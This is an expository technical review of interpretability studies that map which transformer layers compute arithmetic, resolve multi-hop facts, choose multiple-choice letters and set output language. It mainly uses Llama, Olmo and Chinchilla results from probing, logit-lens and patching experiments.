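To complete "66+75 =" with "141", a model has to read the two numbers and, at some depth, compute their sum, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer and training is unlikely to have stored every possible sum as a separate fact. Several groups have looked for that depth in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and keeps a three-digit number in one token, so their findings can be compared layer by layer.

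### Addition in four stages

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, gave the instruction-tuned version of this model prompts such as "Calculate: 66+75 = ". Yan trained linear probes on the last token's vector after each layer and applied the logit lens to the same vectors. The model solved 93.6% of problems with one to six digits. Its vectors revealed different properties at different depths:

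| Stage | What became readable | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Formula structure | Whether the first number is larger, the second is larger, or both are equal | Accuracy peaks around layer 10 for two-digit numbers and 14 for four-digit ones |
| Core computation | Whether each column carries; the sum, as one of ten classes | Carries climb from about layer 14 and level off by 19; sums rise sharply over layers 16–19 |
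| Numerical abstraction | Each digit of the sum | Accuracy levels off late, after layer 25 by one of Yan's descriptions and 28 by another |
| Output | The right token ranks first in the logit lens | First happens at layers 23–32, and at 29 or 30 for 43% of problems |

The probes typically reached 95% or more at their best layers. Yan interprets the order as a sign that the model computes the sum in steps instead of recalling it.

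The name of the first stage is misleading. A probe can distinguish the three cases only if its input indicates which number is larger, so the last token must already hold some information about the size of both operands by about layer 10.

The second stage has the weakness described in the section on probes, because a linear probe can do the addition itself once both operands have reached the last token. A linear probe that can read both last digits can also detect a carry from the units column by checking whether they add up to 10 or more. The sharp rise at layers 16–19 may therefore show only the layers at which the operands arrive in a precise enough form.

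The last digit of the sum is a better test because it wraps around. Both 3 + 4 and 8 + 9 end in 7, and no weighted sum of the operands' digits follows that pattern. This could explain why the digit probes became accurate at later layers, but only partly. A linear probe could compute the hundreds digit from the operands, yet accuracy on that digit rose at much the same depth as on the others.

In Yan's most convincing result, a hundreds-digit probe trained only on addition reached about 90% on subtraction and 80% on multiplication at its best layers. A probe that was adding the operands itself would have failed on both, so by those layers the vector seems to represent the result.

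Yan ran no interventions and says that the probes can't show whether the model uses the carries. Reversing the units carry after layer 19 in 66 + 75 could test this. If later layers depend on that carry, the model should write 131 instead of 141.

Researchers have verified a carry algorithm in much smaller models. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, trained two-layer transformers to add numbers written one digit per token. The difficulty lies in problems such as 44444 + 55556, where a carry from the units column runs all the way to the first digit, which the model has to write first. The models sort each column into three types:

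- a column that sums to 10 or more always carries;
- a column that sums to 8 or less never does;
- a column that sums to 9 carries only if the column to its right does.

The models then combine these types from right to left before writing the answer. Quirke and colleagues located each step by replacing the output of one attention head or MLP at one position with its mean. In the five-digit model, 36 such components were enough for an accuracy above 99.999%, and all fifteen two-layer addition models they examined used the same algorithm. Because these models learned only addition, they show that a transformer can use a carry algorithm but don't show whether Llama uses one.

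### Causal studies of arithmetic

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) presented an early causal map of arithmetic in pretrained models. It traced how information about the operands and the operator moves through the network, but did not establish how the model produces the result from that information.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B four-token prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at one position with its output on an unrelated problem. The first MLP affected the answer at the operand and operator positions. A few heads copied information from those positions to the last one, where the middle and late MLPs had a strong effect. When the researchers set the output of every component outside this circuit to its mean,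 the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit.

Nikankin and colleagues then examined single neurons. In the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the arithmetic, and most of these followed simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. If other neurons raised the logits of numbers ending in 8 (an invented case), only 158, 168 and 178 would get both boosts, and a third rule could raise one of them above the others. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because no single neuron computes the answer and the rules need no particular order.

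An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. It accepted a match when the overlap between the prompts that activate a neuron and the prompts that fit the rule exceeded 0.6, so many of these rules may be approximate.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly mechanism. They find that models represent a number as a point on a helix. The position along the helix gives the number's size, and the position around it gives a remainder, such as the last digit if one turn takes ten steps. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles:

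cos(2π(a + b)/10) = cos(2πa/10) cos(2πb/10) − sin(2πa/10) sin(2πb/10)

Because of the products on the right, a linear probe can't get the last digit of a sum from the operands' circles alone, so some layer has to multiply. In one of the three models studied, MLPs 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19–27, with a few attention heads, turn it into logits. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum fitted the last token's vectors better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

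The helix and the heuristics may describe the same computation. A neuron that favours certain last digits could be reading them from such a circle. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one component of a more complex mechanism.

### When the operands reach the last token

Neither account establishes how early the last token needs the operands. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested this by removing as much communication between tokens as Llama 3 8B could tolerate on problems like A + B + C:

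1. They let the model run for a number of layers, then replaced the vector at each token with its average over problems that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The average keeps the token's own value and the general form of the task, and removes everything specific to the other operands.
2. In the following layers, they let the last token attend to all the others, while every other token could attend only to itself and the start-of-text token.
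3. After that, they cut the last token off in the same way.

The model did not need the operands to interact in the first 15 layers. After that, the last token needed access to the other tokens in only layers 16 and 17 (15 and 16 in the paper, which counts from 0). With this limited access, the model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the intact model got right. Blocking the interaction for the first 16 layers instead made performance collapse.

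Mamidanna and colleagues also tested the intact model, since a stripped-down network might use a route that the full one doesn't use. They blocked the last token's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 16 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking it in layer 17 affected all but two tasks. Of the 64 heads in these two layers, five were enough to keep 95.5% accuracy in the stripped-down network, and three of those five each attended mainly to a different operand.

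The route works less well for some operations, prompts and models. It kept 71% of the model's correct answers on multiplication, and only 50% in Llama 3.1 8B. It worked perfectly for "The sum of A and B is" but almost never for a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies or for a line of Python, although the intact model solved nearly all of these. In such prompts, the numbers must reach the last token through other tokens or in other layers. Pythia and GPT-J needed contact between tokens in seven or eight layers instead of two, and even then kept only 44% to 79% of their correct answers.

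### Where the layer ranges agree

The table collects the Llama 3 8B results, with layers counted from 1.

| What happens at the last token | Method | Layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs information from the operands | Averaging activations; blocking attention | 16–17 | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| The full answer becomes readable | Linear probe with 1,000 classes | From about 17 | Nikankin and colleagues |
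| Carries and sums become readable | Linear probes | Level off by about 19 | Yan |
| The answer enters the lens's top three | Logit lens | From about 25 | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| The answer ranks first in the lens | Logit lens | 23–32 | Yan |

The first three rows agree closely. The operands arrive just past the halfway point, and information about the result follows within about three layers. The answer appears in output form only in roughly the last third of the layers. This fits the general pattern in Llama models, where the second half of the layers mostly works on the current token's prediction.

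Yan's comparison probe detected information about both operands at the last token by layer 10. This is compatible with the first row, because the averaging experiment shows only that the model doesn't need that information so early, and the information may be present but unused.

The halfway point may not apply to other models. In the multiplication exchange on Qwen 2.5 7B, patched answers took effect much later.

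### Changing the inputs or the result

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, located the change from operands to result with two interventions on the same prompts. Their main task is calendar arithmetic. For "Four months from January is", the right answer is May, and at each layer they pushed the model towards another month in two ways:

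- The input intervention changes an operand. It takes the average vector for "March" minus the average for "January" and adds it at the token "January". If later layers still read the month from that token, the model should favour July.
- The output intervention changes the result. It groups all prompts by the month the model predicts, takes the average last-token vector for July minus the average for May, and adds it at the last token.

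The input and output interventions use the same score, the change in the logit difference between the new month and the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the input intervention had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and the output intervention had the larger effect in the last third.

The curve for the input effect falls once attention has copied the operand from its own token to others, because changing the original token then comes too late to affect the answer. The curve for the output effect rises once the last token's vector contains something that later layers use as the result. Grouping examples by answer helps separate the result from the operands, since several combinations of month and interval lead to July and averaging over them weakens the information about any one operand. The curves cross at the depth where changing the result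 starts to matter more than changing the inputs.

Haim and McNamee repeated the test with days of the week ("Three days from Monday is") and hours on a clock. The crossing points for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5% of the model's depth, which is less than one layer in Llama. But all three tasks are the same kind of addition in nearly the same wording, so the agreement is weak evidence about other problems.

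The crossing point also depends on how strong each intervention is, since a larger push at the last token would raise the output curve and move the crossing to an earlier layer. The layers where each curve changes are more informative. If the input effect vanishes several layers before the output effect appears, the layers in between are good candidates for the computation. If the curves overlap, the model may still be reading one operand while the answer is already forming.

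In the test of country capitals in Gemma-3-4B-it, information about the country also left the country's token at about two-thirds of the depth, so a crossing there isn't specific to arithmetic. The crossing may show when a model moves information to the last token, whether the task is to calculate or to recall.

### Questions that need two facts

A model completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" must find Texas and then its capital, Austin. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose a 32-layer model can look up state capitals only in layers 12–18. Those layers can use Texas if it is available by layer 10, but if it first appears at layer 20, they have already run, and the model may fail even though it can retrieve each fact separately.

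*Hopping Too Late* (2024), by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, is a study of such questions. As Mamidanna and colleagues summarise it, models resolve the first fact in earlier layers, pass the result to the last token in the middle layers and recall the second fact in later ones. Several tests could support this order in a new model, but they differ in how much they prove:

| Test | Result that fits two steps | What else could explain it |
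|---|---|---|
| Read the vector at "Dallas" with a lens or probe | "Texas" appears in an early layer | The model associates Dallas with Texas but doesn't use the link here |
| Replace Texas with California in that vector | The answer changes to Sacramento | The replacement also contains Sacramento |
| Replace Austin with Sacramento at the same layer | This works less well than replacing the state | The direction for the answer is a poor one at that layer |
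| Replace the state at later and later layers | The effect stops at some depth | The second lookup is over, or the state has moved to another token |
| On a failed question, copy the vector from a late layer into an earlier one and rerun the layers above | The model now answers correctly | A different input happened to help, so random vectors are a necessary control |

The first test doesn't show that the model used the intermediate answer, however early the word appears. A model could have learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin, with Texas readable along the way. Replacing the state rules out a purely direct route, because the change would not affect such a route.

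The Jacobian-lens edits on Gemma-3-4B-it, described earlier, applied the second test. Swapping the state at the city's token usually changed the capital the model gave, but swapping it at the last token rarely did. So the model uses the state where it first appears, and a map that recorded only the last token would miss this step.

In the experiments reported earlier, the third test's result was consistent with two steps in Claude but not in Qwen 3.6 27B, so it doesn't show that every model takes an intermediate step.

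Mamidanna and colleagues see their three-operand sums as evidence against such steps, since the model didn't need to compute A + B at the token for B and add C later. But a sum of three numbers doesn't require an intermediate result. At the last token, the model can gather all three numbers and add them at once, or add two of them first in layers that the experiment left intact. A problem like (A + B) × C would be a better test, because the model can't simply do the multiplication and the addition at the same time.

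### Do harder problems use more layers?

If each step of a problem takes some layers, problems with more steps should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase in their depth score. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this again in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, using short family stories whose difficulty is easier to control. In one, Michael's son is John and John's sister is Elizabeth, so the model should complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories linked two to ten relations, with 100 examples of each length, and every answer was a single token.

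In all the models tested, from GPT-2 to models with 14 billion parameters, the logit lens gave family words a high probability from about two-thirds of the depth onward. In most of the smaller models, the timing was the same for easy and hard stories. In four larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on the easier stories than on the harder ones.

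This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models also did worse on the longer stories. A curve that ends at 20% will seem to rise later than one that ends at 80%, even if both start to rise at the same layer. Comparing only stories the model gets right would remove this problem.

Curth and colleagues also patched one relation at a time to trace the layers at which information about it left its own token and reached the last one. With longer stories, the information left its token at earlier layers, so the models seemed to use more layers to combine the relations. It also reached the last token earlier on average, but not in stories with more varied relations.

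Before the change, the main patching stories contained only brothers and sisters. A chain of siblings leads to "brother" or "sister" whatever its length, so a longer story adds text without necessarily requiring more reasoning. The varied stories, in which information leaves its token earlier, therefore give the more reliable result.

The effect was clearer after training on the task. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either updating all the weights or using LoRA to train only small additions to the attention matrices. Both methods made the models use more layers to combine relations in longer stories. When all the weights were updated, the right answer also appeared in later layers for harder stories, especially in the larger models.

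But full training destroyed the models' general language ability, and they did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relations, longer than any they had trained on. The LoRA models kept their language ability and coped with the longer stories, though their answers appeared at about the same depth regardless of length. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to use all its layers on the training problems has none left for longer ones, and that general language ability takes up some layers.

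These results don't necessarily contradict Csordás and colleagues, whose score averages over all the tokens of an answer and could hide a difference at the one token where the model combines the facts. The new task measures that token directly. In pretrained models, depth use probably varies a little with difficulty, but far less than it would if each step needed its own group of layers. Researchers can therefore use a map from two-step problems as a first guess for five-step ones, but they should measure again in any model trained further on the task.

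### Reasoning written out over many tokens

All these maps describe a single forward pass, in which the model runs through its layers once to predict one token. When a model works out 17 × 24 in writing, it may produce "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", using a separate pass for each token.

Writing a result down as a token lets every layer use it. Attention in each layer reads earlier tokens' streams as they entered that layer, so if a result forms at layer 25 of one token, later tokens can read it internally only from layer 26 upwards. A written result instead enters the next pass at layer 1. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens can thus apply up to 3,200 layers in sequence. Curth and colleagues cite theoretical work that attributes the benefit of written reasoning to this extra depth.

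A map made at the final answer would miss most of this. Just before "408", the model only has to add 340 and 68, because it did the multiplication many tokens earlier. Researchers need to make a separate map for each type of step and define positions by their role in the solution. They also have to check that the model relies on the intermediate results it wrote, for instance by changing 68 to 78 and seeing whether the answer becomes 418.

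In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues mapped how layers depend on one another across many forward passes as Qwen3-8B wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. They skipped layers and subtracted their contributions, as described in the section on removing a layer's output, and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. The middle layers tended to cause the largest changes in every version of the test. The most relevant version for written reasoning skips a layer only while the model reads the question. It shows that the middle layers' outputs at the question's tokens still affect the model's processing when it writes the solution.

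Zhang and colleagues conclude that abstract reasoning forms mainly in the middle layers. The maps alone don't support that, since they measure changes in later activations, not in accuracy. Layers that many later layers depend on would cause large changes on any text, so comparing these maps with maps for ordinary prose would help show whether the pattern is specific to reasoning.

A probe experiment gives more direct support. The prompts contained patterns such as ABBA, written as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. Probes trained on one vocabulary recognised the patterns in the other best when they used what the middle layers added to the residual stream. The words themselves became harder to identify there. This is evidence that the middle layers represent the patterns abstractly, though the task was much simpler than the mathematics problems.

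Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy as they removed attention heads from Gemma3-12B-IT. They had scored each pair of heads by how well the two together predicted their own next outputs, beyond what either predicted alone, as the model generated text. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell most when they removed the high-scoring heads first, and less when they removed heads in random order. But the high-scoring heads were concentrated in the interior layers, while the random ones came from nearly all layers. Removing random heads from the same layers as the high-scoring ones would show whether the score identifies heads that matter for reasoning or just layers that are sensitive to removal.

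## Which layers turn an answer into the required output

A model that has worked out 23 × 17 still has to write the result in the form the prompt requires. The next token might be 391, the digit 3, the word "three", an option letter or an opening quotation mark. This step, called formatting, is easy to confuse with computing the answer, because removing a layer that does either one lowers the score.

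Multiple-choice questions are a convenient test case because researchers can change an answer's label without changing the answer. They can shuffle the options, so that "yellow" moves from A to C, or rename the labels from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

### Choosing the letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied this step in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 80 layers. Choosing the letter of an answer was a separate skill from knowing the answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 32% when the researchers compared the likelihoods of the answer texts, but only 26%, about the same as guessing, when the model had to give the letter. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 65% with the first method and 68% with the second.

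They used direct logit attribution to find 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, that made up 80% of the positive direct contributions to the right letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. The heads they studied most closely work in two steps:

1. "Content gatherer" heads, the most prominent of them in layer 24, attend from the last token to the text of the right option.
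2. "Correct letter" heads, the strongest of them in layer 40, attend to the label of that option and copy it to the output.

Each label comes before its option text, so the vector at "B" can't contain the text of option B. The correct letter heads seem to match partly on a label's place in the list, such as "second item", and partly on the letter itself. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A–D with random capital letters, the features they had isolated recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

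Their score was the right letter's logit minus the average logit of the four letters. A component that raises all four logits equally doesn't change this score, although it may be what makes the model answer with a letter at all. The map therefore covers only the choice between letters, which is one part of formatting.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, compared patching with the logit lens in three newer models. Their main example is Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They took questions that the model answered correctly, moved the right option to another place in the list, and patched the last token's stream from one version into the other. When they patched at layer 24 or later, the model wrote the letter that was right in the source prompt. A single attention head in layer 24 caused the effect. In the logit lens, however, the right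 letter rose mainly at layers 26 and 29.

The answer in words was the same in both versions. If the patched vector had held only "yellow", later layers could have found "yellow" in the new prompt and output its new letter. The vector at layer 24 must therefore already specify a position in the list or a letter.

Unusual labels revealed a later step. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the lens first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right labels at layer 29. Patches from prompts with the unusual labels likewise made Olmo write those labels reliably only from layer 29 onward. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23 of 28.

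### The "hard decision layer"

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, claim that each model has a fixed layer at which it commits to an option. They apply the logit lens at every layer and rank the four option letters against each other. The hard decision layer is the layer l with the largest value of

rank(l − 1) − rank(l)

where rank(l) is the average rank, at layer l, of the option that the model finally picks. Random ranking would give 2.5, and 1 means that the option is first on every question. (The formula printed in the paper has the subtraction the other way round, but the text makes clear that they mean the largest fall.)

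They tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy in the lens before it | Accuracy after it | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
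| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Qwen fits the description well. The average rank of its chosen option went from 2.42 to 1.01 in one layer, and its accuracy hardly changed afterwards. In the other models, the choice seems far less settled. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the chosen option's average rank in Llama was still 1.97 at the hard decision layer. With four options, a different option must have ranked first on at least 32% of questions.

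The layer also moved on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. In Llama, it was back at 18 after fine-tuning. The layer's stability across all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral is some evidence of a distinct decision step. Finding such a layer in each model is not, because every curve has a steepest fall and the definition therefore always returns a layer.

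Removing the layers after this point would hurt multiple-choice performance in Llama and Granite, contrary to what Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest. In their results, Llama gained 17 percentage points on CommonsenseQA between the "after" figure and the last layer, and Granite gained 16. Even Qwen needed its late layers when the labels were Roman numerals. On a set of science questions, its accuracy rose from 57% to 77% with Roman numerals, compared with 70% to 72% with ordinary letters.

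The study includes no interventions, so it shows when the letter becomes readable in output form, which may be later than when the model selects it. In Olmo, patches changed the answer two layers before the first large rise in the lens. Researchers could test the claim in Qwen by patching the stream between shuffled versions of a question just before layer 25. If the patch changed the answer, the model would have selected the letter before that layer.

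### Output language

Translation separates content from form in another way, because the same word can appear in many languages. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 models prompts such as four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower). English made up 89.7% of the models' training text and Chinese 0.13%. In the 80-layer model, the logit lens went through three phases:

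| Layers | Logit lens reading |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Close to uniform over the vocabulary |
| 41–70 | Mostly the English word, "flower" |
| 71–80 | Mostly the Chinese word, 花 |

The lens could be what makes the model appear to translate into English first. The lens compares a vector only with the output vectors of tokens, and softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. If a vector for the idea of a flower gave "flower" a logit 3 higher than 花, the English word would be about 20 times as probable. Wendler and colleagues found that most of the middle-layer vector pointed away from the output vectors. They conclude that the model works with concepts closer to English words than to Chinese ones, so English is a pivot only in a loose sense.

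A tuned lens can't show whether the model passes through English, because it tends to skip ahead to the output and would leave English out of the reading even if the model did.

Patching provides a test that doesn't depend on the lens. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, took the last token's vector from a prompt that translates "book" from German to Italian and inserted it into one that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. In Llama 2 7B, with layers numbered 0–31, the output depended on the layer:

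| Layer patched | Most likely output | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | Lemon in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | Lemon in Italian | The language |
| From about 16 | Book in Italian | The language and the concept |

The last token receives the output language before the concept. In multilingual fact recall the order was the opposite, and the language came after the relation. The difference may arise because the translation prompt names the output language just before the last token, while the model has to fetch the concept from further back.

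The patches also help to interpret the English phase. The vector specifies both the output language and the concept by about layer 16, but in all three sizes of Llama 2, the Chinese word rose sharply in the lens only in the last five layers. The English readings in between therefore can't mean that the output language is still undetermined.

Dumas and colleagues then tested whether languages share a representation of the concept. They averaged the vectors for a word across prompts in five input languages, none of them English, and inserted the average at the word to be translated. The model translated the concept into Chinese at least as well as with a vector from one language. Averaging should have made the translation worse if each language represented the concept in its own incompatible way. Six other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, the latter trained to be multilingual, also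 did better with the average.

This is good evidence for a shared code, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the model translates through English. If the model internally converted each input word to English, averaging would work just as well. A more informative test would use words that English merges. French "savoir" and "connaître" correspond to Spanish "saber" and "conocer", but English uses "know" for both. A model that relied only on the English word should confuse the two when translating from French to Spanish.

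### Confidence and competing tokens in the last layers

The last layers can add a lot to the correct token's logit without changing which token ranks first. Suppose token A leads token B by 4 logits before the last layer, and the last layer doubles the lead to 8. Direct logit attribution credits the last layer with half of the final difference. But if A and B are the only candidates, A's probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%. The last layer in this example strengthens whichever token is already ahead, so if B had led by 4, it would have doubled B's lead instead.

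A layer can also raise every logit by the same amount, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Olmo's last layer did this, which makes its contribution to the letter A look large. Using the logit difference between two letters removes this effect, but also hides layers that raise all the valid letters relative to the rest of the vocabulary. In Olmo, the MLP outputs raised all four letters about equally, while attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 separated the right letter from the others. But in Chinchilla, most of the 13 MLPs favoured one or two letters.

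Worked examples in the prompt mainly made the model favour answering with a letter, and had much less effect on which letter it chose. With three examples, Olmo's last three layers raised the scores of all the answer letters, and the chosen letter ended up with nearly all the probability. Without examples, other tokens kept a larger share of the probability, but accuracy was similar when Wiegreffe and colleagues compared only the four letters.

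Late layers may also reduce the model's confidence. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that later layers weaken logits that are too strong, but they didn't test this, and they note that mixing activations from two prompts could also be the cause. Their idea conflicts with residual sharpening, the proposed last stage in which layers suppress weak candidates, though a model could do both on different prompts.

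Researchers can test whether a late layer selects the answer or only amplifies a choice made earlier by replacing the whole residual stream just before that layer with the one from a shuffled version of the question. If the layer's direct contribution then favors the new letter, the layer was amplifying a choice already present in its input.

### Similar vectors with different predictions

Researchers sometimes compare vectors to see whether two prompts are still distinct at a given layer. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, did this for words such as "bank", which appeared in one sentence about a river and another about money. They measured the cosine distance between the two vectors (1 minus their cosine similarity) and the KL divergence between the lens's predictions for the next token.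 They also patched the vector from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most probable tokens then matched the source sentence. These are the results for words with unrelated meanings:

| Model | Cosine distance: early, middle, late layers | Tokens matching the source after patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
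| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

In all three models, the vectors became more alike in the late layers, but the KL divergence between the predictions peaked there. Scott and colleagues conclude that the difference in meaning survives in a form that cosine distance captures poorly.

For example, suppose two prompts give the vectors (3, 4) and (−3, 4), and the output depends only on the first coordinate. Their cosine distance is 0.72. If later layers double the first coordinate and add 12 to the second, the vectors become (6, 16) and (−6, 16). Their cosine distance falls to 0.25, even though the difference that matters for the output has doubled. Late layers that add the same formatting information to both prompts could have this effect.

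Rising confidence can account for much of the increase in KL divergence. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and each sentence favours a different one with 75% probability. The divergence is 0.55. At 99%, it is 4.5, even though each sentence still favours the same token. The patching result in the late layers is also close to guaranteed, as it is for any patch of the whole stream just before the output.

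A more serious problem is that in at least one pair, "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the sentences are identical up to the ambiguous word. A token's vector can't depend on later words, so the vectors at "pen" must be identical too. Either such pairs contributed distances of zero, or the vectors were measured at a different position from the one described. In other pairs, the deciding word also comes after the ambiguous one, so a difference at the ambiguous word may reflect the preceding text rather than the word's meaning. The study is a useful warning against treating similar vectors as evidence that a distinction has disappeared, but it is weak evidence about when models resolve ambiguity.

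### The format-swap test

Two sets of prompt pairs can separate choosing an answer from formatting it. The first set keeps the answer the same and changes the format. For example, "yellow" is the first option in both prompts, but the options are labeled with letters in one and numbers in the other. The second set keeps the format the same and changes the answer. Researchers patch the last token's entire residual stream at each layer and record the model's output.

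If the model first chooses an option and then finds its label, the results should fall into three ranges:

| Layers | Same answer, letters patched into numbers | Same letters, first option correct patched into second option correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | "1", as without the patch | "B", as without the patch |
| After the choice, before formatting | "1" | "A", from the source prompt |
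| After formatting | "A", from the source prompt | "A" |

In the middle range of layers, the patched vector specifies "first option", and later layers still take that option's label from the prompt being patched.

Olmo fits this pattern. Moving the right option changed the answer starting at layer 24, but patching from lettered prompts into numbered ones pointed to layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the answer and layer 29 the token at that position. This explanation concerns one model, but it also accounts for the late switch with unusual labels.

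Patching a layer's own output instead of the whole stream can be misleading here. A layer that only turns "second option" into "B" writes B on one prompt and A on another, so swapping its output changes the answer even though the layer chose nothing. The label "formatting layers" would therefore need these results:

- Between prompts with the same format and different answers, patching the stream just before these layers already changes the answer.
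- Between prompts with the same answer and different formats, patching the stream just before them leaves the format unchanged, while patching it just after them changes the format.
- In those same-answer pairs, patching only the outputs of these layers also changes the format.
- The pattern holds for labels that the researchers did not use to find the layers.

The order can also be reversed. In Llama 2's translations, patches changed the language from layer 12 and the concept only from about layer 16. The instruction to answer in Italian arrives at layer 12, but later layers still have to carry it out. A lens reading helps to distinguish the arrival of an instruction from the formatting itself. In Olmo, the right label appeared in the lens at layer 29, where the format patches also took effect. In Llama 2, the word in the required language became prominent in the lens only many layers after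 the language patches began to work, so layer 12 is too early to be the formatting step.
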